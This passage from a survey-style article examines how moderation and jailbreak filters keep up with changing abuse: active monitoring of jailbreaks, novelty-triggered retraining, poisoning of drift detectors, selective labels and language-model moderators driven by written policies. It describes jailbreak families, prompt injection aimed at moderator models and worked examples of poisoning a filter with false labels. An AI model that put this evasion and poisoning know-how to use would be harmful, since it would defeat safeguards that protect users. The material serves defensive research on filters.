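Some older methods did much worse. An adaptive random forest that trained on its own labels ended up flagging 92% of the harmless files in a collection of Windows programs, while an ordinary forest without updates flagged 3%. ADAPT reduces this risk by requiring more confidence for "harmless" labels than for "malware" labels. On one Android collection, its thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for "harmless" and 0.63 to 0.70 for "malware". *LFreeDA* (2025), which describes another method for malware, notes that most approaches still use a small supply of labels from human analysts or from sandboxes, which are isolated computers that run suspicious programs to see what they do.

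### Judging a prompt by what it does

Piet and colleagues built something similar to a sandbox for jailbreaks. A jailbreak can take any form, but it has to make a model answer requests that it would normally refuse. Their second method, active monitoring, tests for this effect in three steps:

1. It selects prompts whose answers a separate classifier, OpenAI's moderation service, flags as harmful.
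2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the specific request. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. A program combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model called Mistral 7B. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the prompt counts as a jailbreak.

The different kinds of harm help rule out false alarms. Given a long violent story, the model might continue it regardless of which request the program inserts. All ten answers would then contain only one kind of harm, violence, so the story wouldn't count as a reusable jailbreak.

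At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, and 81.5% of all attempts. The retrained detector caught more, at 99.8%. But active monitoring used no training examples of jailbreaks, and its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months. It was also much better on the two unseen families.

| Unseen family | Prompts tested | Produced a harmful answer | Of these, caught by retrained detector | Of these, caught by active monitoring |
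|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 14% | 79% |

Checking whether a prompt gets harmful answers from the model is the closest counterpart to the landslide detector's corroborating sources. Both depend on what happened, whether the ground moved or the model gave harmful answers, rather than on how anyone worded the text. Attackers can change their wording, but they still need the harmful answers to achieve their aim. The check comes too late to block the first answer, but as with news reports of landslides, the delay matters less for training than for detection.

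The classifier that judges whether the test model's answers are harmful can itself become outdated or misread an answer in an unusual form. The small test model may also be vulnerable to a jailbreak that the protected model would resist, or the reverse. The method looks for reusable jailbreaks, so it can miss one written for a single request.

False positives are a more immediate obstacle to automatic labelling. In a million prompts with 1,000 jailbreaks, active monitoring would find about 815 of them and wrongly flag almost 10,000 harmless prompts, so only 8% of the prompts it flagged would be jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest that active monitoring is better suited to finding new threats for human analysts than to retraining a detector automatically. Analysts would still have far fewer prompts to review, 11,000 instead of a million.

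Abuse filters have no obvious equivalent. An insult affects the people who read it, and a platform can't measure that effect by sending the post to a test audience. Replies, blocks and departures from a conversation might partly indicate it, but users can stage them, and people also block each other over harmless disagreements.

### Treating novelty as a sign of attack

Another way to get labels without people is to assume that unfamiliar prompts are attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a small filter for software such as a toll-road company's customer assistant. The filter converts each prompt into a vector and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one, allowing for the usual spread of the data. If the smaller distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts, the filter treats the prompt as a new attack and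 learns from it using LoRA, the same low-compute training method that DriftGuard uses.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts (314 safe and 640 unsafe). The filter flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as new, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It reached its best detection rate on a kind of jailbreak after a median of two updates, each using one prompt. LlamaGuard, a larger filter from Meta, needed four. A single version trained on all ten kinds in turn caught every jailbreak in the test sets.

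But every unfamiliar prompt in these tests was an attack. The ordinary prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so the tests didn't measure how the filter handles harmless prompts in an unfamiliar form. The precision implies that the filter flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts as new, or 3.5%. If 100,000 daily prompts included 100 attacks and the filter made this mistake equally often on harmless prompts, it would collect about 95 attacks and 3,500 harmless prompts, and then learn to block all of them.

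The high detection rates after updating are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a filter that blocked everything would catch every attack. Yang and colleagues checked for this with the 954 ordinary prompts, and the updated AdaptiveGuard had an F-score of 0.85. A version that updated all its parameters scored 0.80, as would a filter that blocked all 954 prompts, if the score counts unsafe prompts as positives. AdaptiveGuard did only slightly better than that, and only on familiar kinds of prompt.

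One of the ten attacks consisted of harmful requests translated into Zulu. A Zulu speaker who asked the toll-road assistant how to pay a bill might look just as unfamiliar to the filter. Length could cause similar mistakes, because Yang and colleagues trained the filter only on prompts of under 100 characters, and a customer might describe a billing problem in three paragraphs. If the filter learned to treat such prompts as attacks, it might block the next customer who wrote in the same way.

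Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, ask the narrower question of whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a known method of attack or a new one. For each known method, their detector, Persist-3, calculates how unusual the last ten prompts would be if that method had produced them. It raises an alarm if the prompts fit even the closest method poorly three times in a row. A switch from one known method to another is therefore not supposed to trigger an alarm.

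Persist-3 detected 46% of unseen methods, and an alternative that keeps a memory of the whole stream detected 65%. When Qian and colleagues added either detector to an existing filter, the share of otherwise successful jailbreaks that were intercepted rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. A company could use an alarm to know when it needs new human labels. But the method assumes that the prompts in the stream are attacks, so it doesn't show how to tell a new attack from a new harmless use.

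### People confirm the threat and software writes the examples

A more practical approach is to have people label a few new examples and software generate the rest. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. When the company's security team finds a new threat, it writes a description and collects at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and check them against the team's description. The filter also labels these examples, and training concentrates on the ones it gets wrong or labels with low confidence.

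The people spend about two hours on each threat. Generating the examples takes another five hours, checking them takes three, and training takes six. The total is 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second stage of training. The company's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats this way.

Ming and colleagues also retested AdaptiveGuard on six of those threats. The table gives F-scores, with harmful prompts as the positive class.

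| New threat | Sangfor's filter before updates | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor's filter after all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Requests framed as role play | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
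| False claims about territory | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.99 |

The last two threats used ordinary language, so AdaptiveGuard's novelty detector flagged nothing as new and the filter never updated. On the other four, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples as new, but Ming and colleagues gave the filter the whole training set anyway. The scores therefore overstate its ability to find its own labels. A coded insult like "thimble" resembles the threats the detector missed, because nothing about the sentence looks unusual.

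Filters can also wrongly block unfamiliar harmless prompts. Before its update, Sangfor's filter caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. The new training data included harmless role play to teach the filter that role play alone was not a violation. After the update, it blocked 1.7% of the harmless requests and caught 98% of the harmful ones. AdaptiveGuard got the same harmless examples in this comparison, but on its own it would have none, because it treats every new prompt it learns from as an attack.

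Sangfor's staff chose the threats and decided which test prompts were harmful, so the high scores partly measure agreement with the company's rules. Those rules reflect Chinese content regulations, and another company might label the claims about territory differently. The updated filter scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on published versions of the three disguises, which are a more independent test.

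Public sources can also supply the first examples. Sangfor's team reads research papers and security forums as well as customer complaints. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that updates itself from outside resources and from feedback on its own decisions. The filter detected 93.1% of jailbreak prompts across more than ten kinds of attack, and both types of update improved detection. Published jailbreaks are easy to collect because the people who publish them want others to use them. A platform can't find a new word in public sources if a private group shares it only among its members.

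Sangfor's system failed to handle only one threat, an attack in a language with little training data. The models that wrote the examples were weak in that language, and the security team took over after two failed attempts. The 16 hours also start only when someone has noticed a threat. To find threats that nobody has named yet, the system looks for conversations unlike its training data and alerts the team once at least 30 of them form a group. A small community with its own coded language might never produce that many.

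## Can retraining make a filter worse?

Retraining gives users some influence over what a filter learns. They can plant false labels, or imitate harmless users so closely that new labels no longer help. The filter also changes its own training data by removing posts. An update that catches more abuse may also start blocking harmless users.

### Faking a change

Poisoning is sending data intended to corrupt a model the next time it is trained. Drift detectors give attackers an extra way to do this, because a detector that triggers retraining whenever the data change will also trigger it when someone fakes a change.

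*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) divides poisoning attacks into two types. Instance-based poisoning adds individual corrupted items, such as insults labelled harmless. It doesn't set off false alarms, but it can slow the filter's adaptation to real drift. Concept-based poisoning adds a group of similar items that looks like a real new pattern. It can trigger retraining when nothing has changed, or make the filter adapt in the wrong direction during a real change. Reviewers also lose time on the fake items, even when they recognize them.

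Retraining can make a filter worse even when the labels are correct. Suppose a group posts hundreds of insults containing "sunflower", a word that a rival community uses as its emblem. Reviewers correctly label the posts as abuse, and the retrained filter may then also block the rival community's harmless posts that contain the word.

Korycki and Krawczyk's remedy is a drift detector that tries to ignore poison. It is a small neural network that learns to compress recent items and reconstruct them. For an item with features x and label y, and reconstructed values x̂ and ŷ, the error is

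R = √( Σ(x_i − x̂_i)² + Σ(y_k − ŷ_k)² )

The program averages this error over small batches and tracks its trend. It signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps predict the later one. Two additions make the network harder to poison. One reduces the influence of extreme items during training, and the other switches off inputs that look corrupted.

The researchers found no recorded attacks to test the new detector on, so they added their own to 12 data streams, including sensor readings, network attacks and particle physics. In one experiment they changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the items at random. In another they inserted between 10 and 100 fake patterns of 250 items each. The detector ranked ahead of five existing ones on every stream in both experiments, and it stayed ahead when only 5% to 30% of the items had labels. The size of its lead is unclear because the paper defines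 its robustness score as a loss, but its tables treat higher values as better.

With the most fake patterns, the classifiers that relied on existing detectors reportedly did worse than random guessing. That is surprising, since 100 patterns of 250 items each make up at most 2.5% of any stream. The classifiers must have kept making mistakes long after each pattern ended, and the paper doesn't explain why.

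None of the streams contained posts, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt their poisoned data to the new detector. The method also relies on real drift growing over time while attacks stay small and intermittent. But a new coded insult is rare at first too, so a detector that filters out small groups of odd posts might filter out the first insulting uses of "thimble" along with the poisoned data.

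Ordinary drift alarms don't reliably show whether data has been poisoned. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of connected devices, used the drift detector EDDM during attacks that flipped labels. The alarms showed no clear overlap with the poisoned items, and the defence under test didn't help consistently. In Yang and colleagues' malware study, however, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful when a drift detector chose which files humans would inspect.

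### Mass reports that spam is not spam

Attackers have tried to poison at least one large filter. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any worked.

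People also use feedback against harmless targets. In 2017 a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the app stores. A filter that learned directly from user reports would be open to the same tactic.

An attack may need few false labels. Suppose a filter blocks a word if more than half of the labelled posts containing it are labelled abusive. For "thimble", the platform has 120 posts labelled abusive and 80 labelled harmless. If the group adds 40 insults and gets them labelled harmless, exactly half of the 240 posts are labelled abusive, and the retrained filter stops blocking the word.

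One account could supply all 40 labels, but if the platform accepts at most two per account, the group needs 20 accounts. Bursztein recommends either such a limit or giving each further report from the same user less weight. Limits make an attack harder but don't rule it out, because attackers can buy accounts and internet addresses on black markets. Bursztein therefore also advises checking whether feedback is authentic and combining it with other signals before penalizing anyone.

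### When abuse and harmless posts look the same

Retraining can also fail when every label is correct. Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013) introduced data nullification in *Approaches to adversarial drift*. In this attack, evaders imitate harmless items so closely that the two classes overlap in every feature the classifier uses. Sethi and Kantardzic explain that retraining on the same features then can't separate the classes, so the defender has to find new features and collect new data.

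Suppose 300 insults and 300 harmless posts all consist of the sentence "thimbles everywhere you look these days". A filter that reads only the text has to give all 600 the same score. It will make 300 mistakes whichever way it decides, and more labels wouldn't reduce that number.

A filter that checks every feature can lead attackers to exact copies of harmless items. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) extends the earlier two-feature example of this to any number of yes-or-no features. With ten features, a filter that checks all ten lets through only one in 1,024 random attempts, but any attempt that gets through is an exact copy. A filter that checks only one of the ten lets through half of all random attempts, and one in 512 of those is an exact copy.

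They also tested this with simulated attacks on a classifier that separates people from bots by their mouse movements. A strict version, trained to accept only what closely resembled human behaviour, let through 88% of the attacks, compared with 99% for an ordinary classifier. However, 23% of the attacks on the strict version fell within the region of normal human behaviour, compared with 1% for the ordinary one. On artificial data with ten features, the strict version let through only 4% of attacks, but the share in the harmless region was 67%, compared with 10% for the ordinary classifier.

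The exact percentages may be unreliable. The researchers apparently measured that region with the same kind of classifier as the strict filter, so the two figures for the strict version should roughly agree, but they don't. Their attackers could also submit anything the classifier would accept, whereas users who disguise an insult still need people to recognize it as one.

Making a filter's answers partly random hinders attackers only until they adapt. When Sethi and colleagues tried it, the success rate of simple attacks fell by 22.9% on average, but attackers who sent every probe five times and kept only those the filter always accepted recovered most of that loss.

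A better response is to give the filter more context, such as the forum and the author's earlier posts, which may let it distinguish between posts with identical text. This takes longer than a weekly update because engineers have to build the new features and reviewers need to see the context when they label posts.

### Learning only from what got through

Filters can also damage their own training data even when no one is attacking them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never find out whether the people they refused a loan would have repaid it. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are visible only after certain decisions. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the areas with this problem.

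Retraining produced a worse fraud filter at the payment company Stripe. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat, describes how the company trained a model on past payments and used it to block risky ones. A year later, it trained a new model with the same method, features and amount of data, and the new model was much worse. Manapat says fraudsters do adapt, but attributes most of the drop to the first model, which had blocked much of the fraud that the second one needed to learn from. A new model trained on the fraud that got through becomes biased towards what Manapat calls "residual fraud", the kinds that the old model tended to miss. The talk gives no accuracy figures, so how much each cause contributed is uncertain.

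*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds this problem to the theory of performative prediction. In the notation used earlier, D(θ_t) is the distribution of posts that people write while filter θ_t is running. Let D̃(θ_t) be the part of it that the filter lets through. A platform that trains only on surviving posts chooses

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D̃(θ_t)

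This can be a poor filter for D(θ_t), which still includes everything the old filter removed. In one of the paper's examples, all the remaining visible cases have the same label, so a filter can't learn from them how to tell the classes apart.

A hypothetical three-week example shows how this could happen. Each week, an old slur appears in 600 abusive posts and 100 harmless ones, perhaps because the harmless posts quote it to complain about it. The word "thimble" appears in 300 abusive posts and 200 harmless ones. Nobody changes their words. The first filter blocks only posts containing the slur. Each week, the platform deletes whatever the filter blocks, then trains the next filter only on that week's surviving posts. The new filter blocks a word if more than half of the surviving posts containing it are abusive, and allows any word that appears in none of them.

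| Week | Word blocked | Abusive posts missed | Harmless posts blocked | Posts left for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slur | 300 | 100 | "Thimble": 300 abusive, 200 harmless |
| 2 | "Thimble" | 600 | 200 | The slur: 600 abusive, 100 harmless |
| 3 | The slur | 300 | 100 | "Thimble": 300 abusive, 200 harmless |

The second filter is worse than the first because the first removed every example of the slur. If the platform had kept and labelled the removed posts, it would have blocked both words from the second week on. It would then have missed no abuse but would have blocked 300 harmless posts a week.

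Stripe solved this by letting through a small random share of the payments it would normally block and giving them extra weight in training. A payment let through with probability p counts as 1/p payments. If the invented platform let through 5% of posts with the slur, that would be about 30 abusive posts and 5 harmless ones. Each would count as 20 posts, which restores the original 600 and 100. Manapat prefers to let through more cases near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with high scores.

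Abuse filters can get much of this information with less harm to users. No one can learn whether a cardholder would have disputed a blocked payment, but a reviewer can still read a removed post. The platform can therefore keep removed posts and have reviewers label a random sample without showing them to anyone else. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) describes a collection that contains 2,831,664 Reddit comments removed by moderators. Researchers built it by saving comments as people posted them and checking 24 hours later which ones were gone. A removal shows only what a moderator decided, so someone still has to check the labels.

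Records of moderators' decisions have gaps too. *Venire* (2024), which describes a system for sending difficult cases to a panel of moderators, points out that moderators choose which cases in their queue to decide. A fair test set would also need labels from outside the queue. User reports can't provide all of these, since readers can't report a post that the filter has removed.

If people leave the platform, nobody can label the posts they would have written. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) warns that reports from abused children give a skewed sample, because children under an offender's influence are unlikely to report. It predicts that when only metadata is available, there will be too few good labels to keep classifiers useful as offenders adapt.

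### Old abuse can come back

The filter in the three-week example stopped catching the slur because the posts it had deleted were missing from its training data. A platform that keeps every post can have the same problem if it retrains only on recent ones. Suppose the slur falls out of use for six months and the filter is retrained on the last three months of posts. The training data then has no examples of the slur, so the filter may miss it when people start using it again.

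Two earlier results fit this pattern, though neither study followed old abuse as it returned. Monthly updates to the COVID-19 misinformation classifiers failed, and the Italian filter missed more hateful tweets when trained only on newer tweets. Forgetting is only one possible explanation for the Italian result, because the older collection may have been better for training.

The simplest protection is to keep a sample of old abuse in every training set. Storing old classifiers, as the landslide detector did, can also help. But old examples need occasional checking. A post that reviewers correctly labelled harmless when "thimble" was only a sewing term may now train the filter to miss abuse that uses the word.

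### Harmless users can pay for an update

Retraining a filter to catch a new insult may also make it block people who use the word in its ordinary sense. A platform can easily overlook this if it measures only the overall false positive rate.

Suppose a platform gets 999,000 harmless posts and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them. After an update, the filter also flags every post containing "thimble", including 300 harmless ones. The overall false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.03%. But if 250 of those 300 posts come from a sewing forum whose members wrote 1,000 harmless posts in all, the forum's false positive rate rises from 1% to about 26%.

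The same can happen to people who use a reclaimed slur among themselves. After a wave of attacks, most new labelled examples of the word may be abusive, and retraining on them raises the score of every post that contains it. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Like trainer, like bot?* that moderation classifiers depend on the norms of the people who label their training data. If reviewers treat every use of the word as an insult, the filter will learn to do so too.

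Later updates can make the error permanent. If the platform assumes all its removals were correct, it will train the next filter on the 300 harmless "thimble" posts as examples of abuse. If it deletes the posts instead, the next filter will have fewer harmless examples to learn from.

To find this kind of harm, a platform has to compare false positive rates between groups, using a random sample that includes removed posts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a comparison based only on accepted cases misses any disparity among the rejected ones. For a filter that removes whatever it flags, the rejected cases include every wrongful removal. The paper considers using a model to predict the missing labels, but a model that shares the filter's blind spots may label the same harmless posts abusive.

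Adding harmless examples to the training data can prevent much of the damage from retraining when the harmful and harmless uses of a new term differ in wording or context, as Sangfor's update for role-play requests showed. Where the filter can't tell the uses apart, the platform can send posts with the term to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically.

### Testing an update and taking it back

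Bursztein recommends that every new filter pass a fixed test before release. The test set should contain known attacks and normal content, with labels that people have checked carefully. The test can show that an updated filter no longer catches an old slur or that poisoning has damaged it. But the test won't show that the filter has started to block "sunflower" unless the set includes harmless posts with that word. The platform therefore also needs a fresh test set with both harmful and harmless uses of terms the filter has recently learned.

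Delaying the release can catch problems that neither set covers. During the delay, called a dark launch, the new filter scores live posts while the old one still makes the decisions. In the sewing example, the overall false positive rate hardly moved, but comparing the two filters post by post would show almost 600 newly flagged posts with one word in common. Reviewers could read a sample and see that half were harmless.

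A dark launch can't show how users will respond to the new filter, because they are still dealing with the old one. To see their response, the platform has to use the new filter on a small share of traffic and compare the results. Even then, people trying to evade the filter may wait until the full release to change their words.

If a bad update still gets through, the platform needs a quick way to stop it. Bursztein advises having controls ready to delay or halt processing while engineers look for the fault. If the platform has kept the previous filter and its thresholds, it can switch back in the meantime. The engineers also have to find and remove any false labels before they retrain, or the retrained filter will learn the same mistake.

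## Can language-model moderators keep up without retraining?

Google is shutting down Perspective, for years the standard tool for scoring toxic comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will run until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to changes in AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. On the support forum for Discourse, a maker of forum software, users preparing for the shutdown discuss switching to general-purpose language models.

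Google retrained Perspective over the years without providing version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. A platform with a fixed threshold could have seen a similar drop in its flags after an update it didn't know about.

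A conventional filter computes a score f(x; θ) from a post x and its settings θ, and only training changes θ. A language-model moderator computes f(x, c; θ), where c is text that the platform supplies along with the post, such as a written policy, a few past decisions or the definition of a word. The platform can change c in minutes without changing θ.

### Editing the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download and run. The platform supplies its policy and a post, and the model writes out its reasoning and a decision. The same model can therefore enforce a gaming forum's rule about cheating or a review site's rule about fake reviews. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which was rewarded in training for matching human experts' judgments about how a policy applies.

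To deal with "thimble", the invented insult from earlier, a platform would add a sentence to its policy saying that the word can be a slur for an ethnic minority. The model would apply that sentence to the next post it read, with no new training data. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) argues generally that rewriting the prompt can replace retraining, and OpenAI reports that it updates policies for Safety Reasoner faster than it could retrain a classifier.

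OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model on an internal test, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because each test item came with several policies and an answer counted only if the model was right about all of them. The report doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each.

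Even so, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. Reasoning about every post also takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing OpenAI used. So for topics such as biology and self-harm, the company runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they select.

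This arrangement can undo the benefit of editing the policy. Suppose a platform gets 1,000 abusive posts, of which 300 use "thimble". The small classifier passes 665 of the other 700 to the language model, but none of the 300. Even a perfect language model would miss the remaining 335 posts, whether or not the policy mentioned "thimble". The platform would also have to change the first stage, for example by sending every post that contains the word to the language model.

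Users also gain a new way to attack the filter, because a post can contain instructions to the model that reads it. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models say a phrase that their instructions prohibited. The attempts failed 73% of the time against the larger safeguard model and 51% against the smaller one. The tests used a chat setting, which the models aren't intended for, so the rates may differ for moderation. Because the models are free to download, people can also test wordings on their own copy without risking an account, though they would have to guess the platform's policy.

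Changing the prompt may be quick, but Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that people still have to write the new prompt, evaluate it and try it out. A policy written for moderators may need different wording for a model. Instructions from the company that built the model can also override the platform's when the two conflict.

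### Adding examples to a library

Some platforms may find it easier to give a model examples than to write a rule. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Meta that works from examples. It stores safe and unsafe prompts with explanations. For each new prompt, it finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, and gives all four to a language model trained to classify prompts using such examples. New examples take effect within minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

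Chen and colleagues tested this on an unfamiliar collection of prompts for image generators. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the model ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. Adding 1,691 examples from this collection and another raised the score from 0.229 to 0.791. Averaged over the original prompts and eight disguised versions, the score rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with 212 added examples and to 0.677 with all 1,691.

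The improvement may come partly from how the researchers built the collection. Its safe examples were captions of ordinary photographs, while its unsafe ones came from a separate set of prompts. The added examples could have taught the model to tell the two sources apart, which would not help it detect a coded term in otherwise ordinary posts.

In another test, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library. The model then labeled 99.5% of safe prompts unsafe, but only 12.3% of unsafe prompts safe. They attribute the difference to the base model's safety training. Reversing the whole library is a harsher test than a normal update, but the result suggests that adding examples works better for making this filter flag something new than for making it stop flagging something. A platform that wants to allow reclaimed slurs might struggle to do so with examples alone.

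*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses stored cases to decide how to label a post. The system, built at the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, turns each post into a structured summary of its riskiest-looking passages, main claim and topic. It then finds the 16 most similar stored cases. Each case has a similarity threshold, and if the new post meets it, the case counts as one vote for its own label. Posts with no votes go to human reviewers. When the policy changes, people relabel the cases.

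The dataset contained 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 moderators sorted into four levels of risk. The library held 40,000 of these posts, and 5,000 others formed the test set. A revised policy changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table shows averages over the four levels.

| Filter | Precision before the change | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
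|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

CaseLaw lost hardly any accuracy, but the comparison may not be fair, because the other two filters may not have been updated. A filter that is right 77% of the time would be right roughly 62% to 66% of the time if a fifth of the labels changed and its answers did not. The other two filters scored about that. The experiment shows that relabelling cases can work without retraining, but not that it works better than retraining on the same new labels.

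Relabelling is also a lot of work. If the changes were spread evenly, the moderators had to relabel about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases. And the test changed the rules while the posts stayed the same, which is the reverse of what happens when users invent a new word. The step that picks out risky passages stays fixed, so it might leave out a remark about thimbles before the system searches for similar cases.

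Whether past decisions help also depends on the model. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) compared Jev and Laya, two models that read text but return only a choice or a number. They gave each model written rules, the five most similar past decisions, or both. Past decisions generally helped Jev choose the right rule and recognize harmful posts. They often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. A platform that tracked only the number of flags could mistake a rise for an improvement.

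### Looking up a word

A model could also look up how people currently use a word. The closest published work consists of research experiments in which people had already found the definitions. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) gave a language model a Reddit post, a slang term and a glossary definition, and asked whether the post used the term in that sense. In a second version, the model got the whole glossary for that part of Reddit and had to find the slang itself. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* used a similar prompt that gave the model the definition of a coded political term and ten sentences to check.

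A live search could save people from writing definitions when a public page already explains the term. But the model might not search for "thimble", because it doesn't look like slang. Giving the model the whole glossary avoids this problem, though only for words that someone has already added. If the public can edit the glossary, a group could add false definitions.

### Misuse filters that still need training

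Anthropic also starts from a written document, which it calls a constitution, but uses it to generate artificial examples for training the filter. The constitution describes permitted and restricted content. Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, quotes Anthropic as saying that this approach allows it to "rapidly adapt to new threat models through constitution updates".

The constitution makes labels easier to produce, much as Sangfor's short threat descriptions did, but these updates still involve retraining. When Anthropic revised the biology filter for its model Claude Fable 5, it first rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then created new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught harmful requests. The new filter blocks far fewer harmless questions about biology.

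The artificial examples may also differ from what users write. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later version of the filters, suggests that training data closer to real traffic could improve them. Updates can also temporarily affect harmless users. In June 2026, Fortune quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying users might see more false positives while the company refined another set of Fable 5 classifiers to respond to new threats.

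### Could this solve the drift problem?

A good policy describes meanings, so it doesn't have to list every word. A rule against insulting people for their ethnicity covers "thimble" as soon as the model can interpret the word correctly, and large models can interpret a great many words. In the Chinese test described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash caught most of the harmful sentences that Perspective missed.

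*Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) likewise found that language models recognized several semi-coded insults for Muslims. In one example, though, the model seems to have mistaken a name used as an insult for the target's real name. The researchers suspected it would have struggled to recognize the post as hateful without a more obvious insult in the same sentence.

If the model doesn't recognize a word, the platform can define it in a sentence in the policy. Old terms can stay there, so the filter is less likely to stop catching them than a classifier retrained only on recent posts. False user reports can't directly corrupt the policy, because people write it.

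Speed matters most against people who change their words on purpose. In the earlier example of a group that wrote 100 insults a week, weekly retraining missed a full week of insults after each switch. If the platform noticed each switch and edited its policy within a day, only about 14 insults would get through. To stay undetected, the group would also have to teach its readers a new word every day, and it would soon lose some of them.

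This argument assumes that the model applies a new definition correctly and that the platform learns of the new word quickly. There is some evidence on the first assumption.

### New words and old benchmarks

The *Hatevolution* experiments tested what models had learned in training, since the prompts for classifying hate speech didn't explain any new terms. GPT-4o's steady detection rate on the Reddit posts supports the optimistic view, but the posts all predate the end of its training data, so the experiment couldn't show how it would handle a word invented after its training.

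Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences, where one sentence in each pair contained a recently coined term. Six of the models changed their answer between the two sentences in more than 10% of the pairs. Larger models weren't always more consistent. The large version of FLAN-Alpaca changed its answer in 4.0% of pairs and the extra-large version in 14.1%. Some models never changed their answer, but most of these gave every sentence the same label.

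Perspective, which Google is withdrawing, had the highest F-score in this test, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences, at 0.71 compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o. But the test seems to have included only about 20 hateful sentences and their rewritten versions, too few to show that Perspective is the better tool. This estimate is based on the score of OpenAI's moderation service, which seems to have labelled every sentence harmless. If it did, only about 6% of the sentences were hateful.

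Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested whether scores on fixed hate speech benchmarks predict how well a model handles changing language. They ranked the 20 models on four benchmarks, and the correlations between these rankings and those from the Reddit test ran from −0.15 to −0.28, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. They call this a clear misalignment, but with only 20 models, the 90% confidence interval for every correlation includes zero. The four benchmarks also agreed only loosely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.36. A platform shouldn't choose a moderator from a published benchmark alone, but these results don't show that the models that do best on benchmarks are worse at keeping up.

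### Can a definition change a model's judgment?

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) audited how well models apply definitions. The audit used 300 posts containing one of three slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Four general-purpose language models, four moderation systems and Perspective had to separate reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. For the systems that only flag content, a flag counted as "derogatory".

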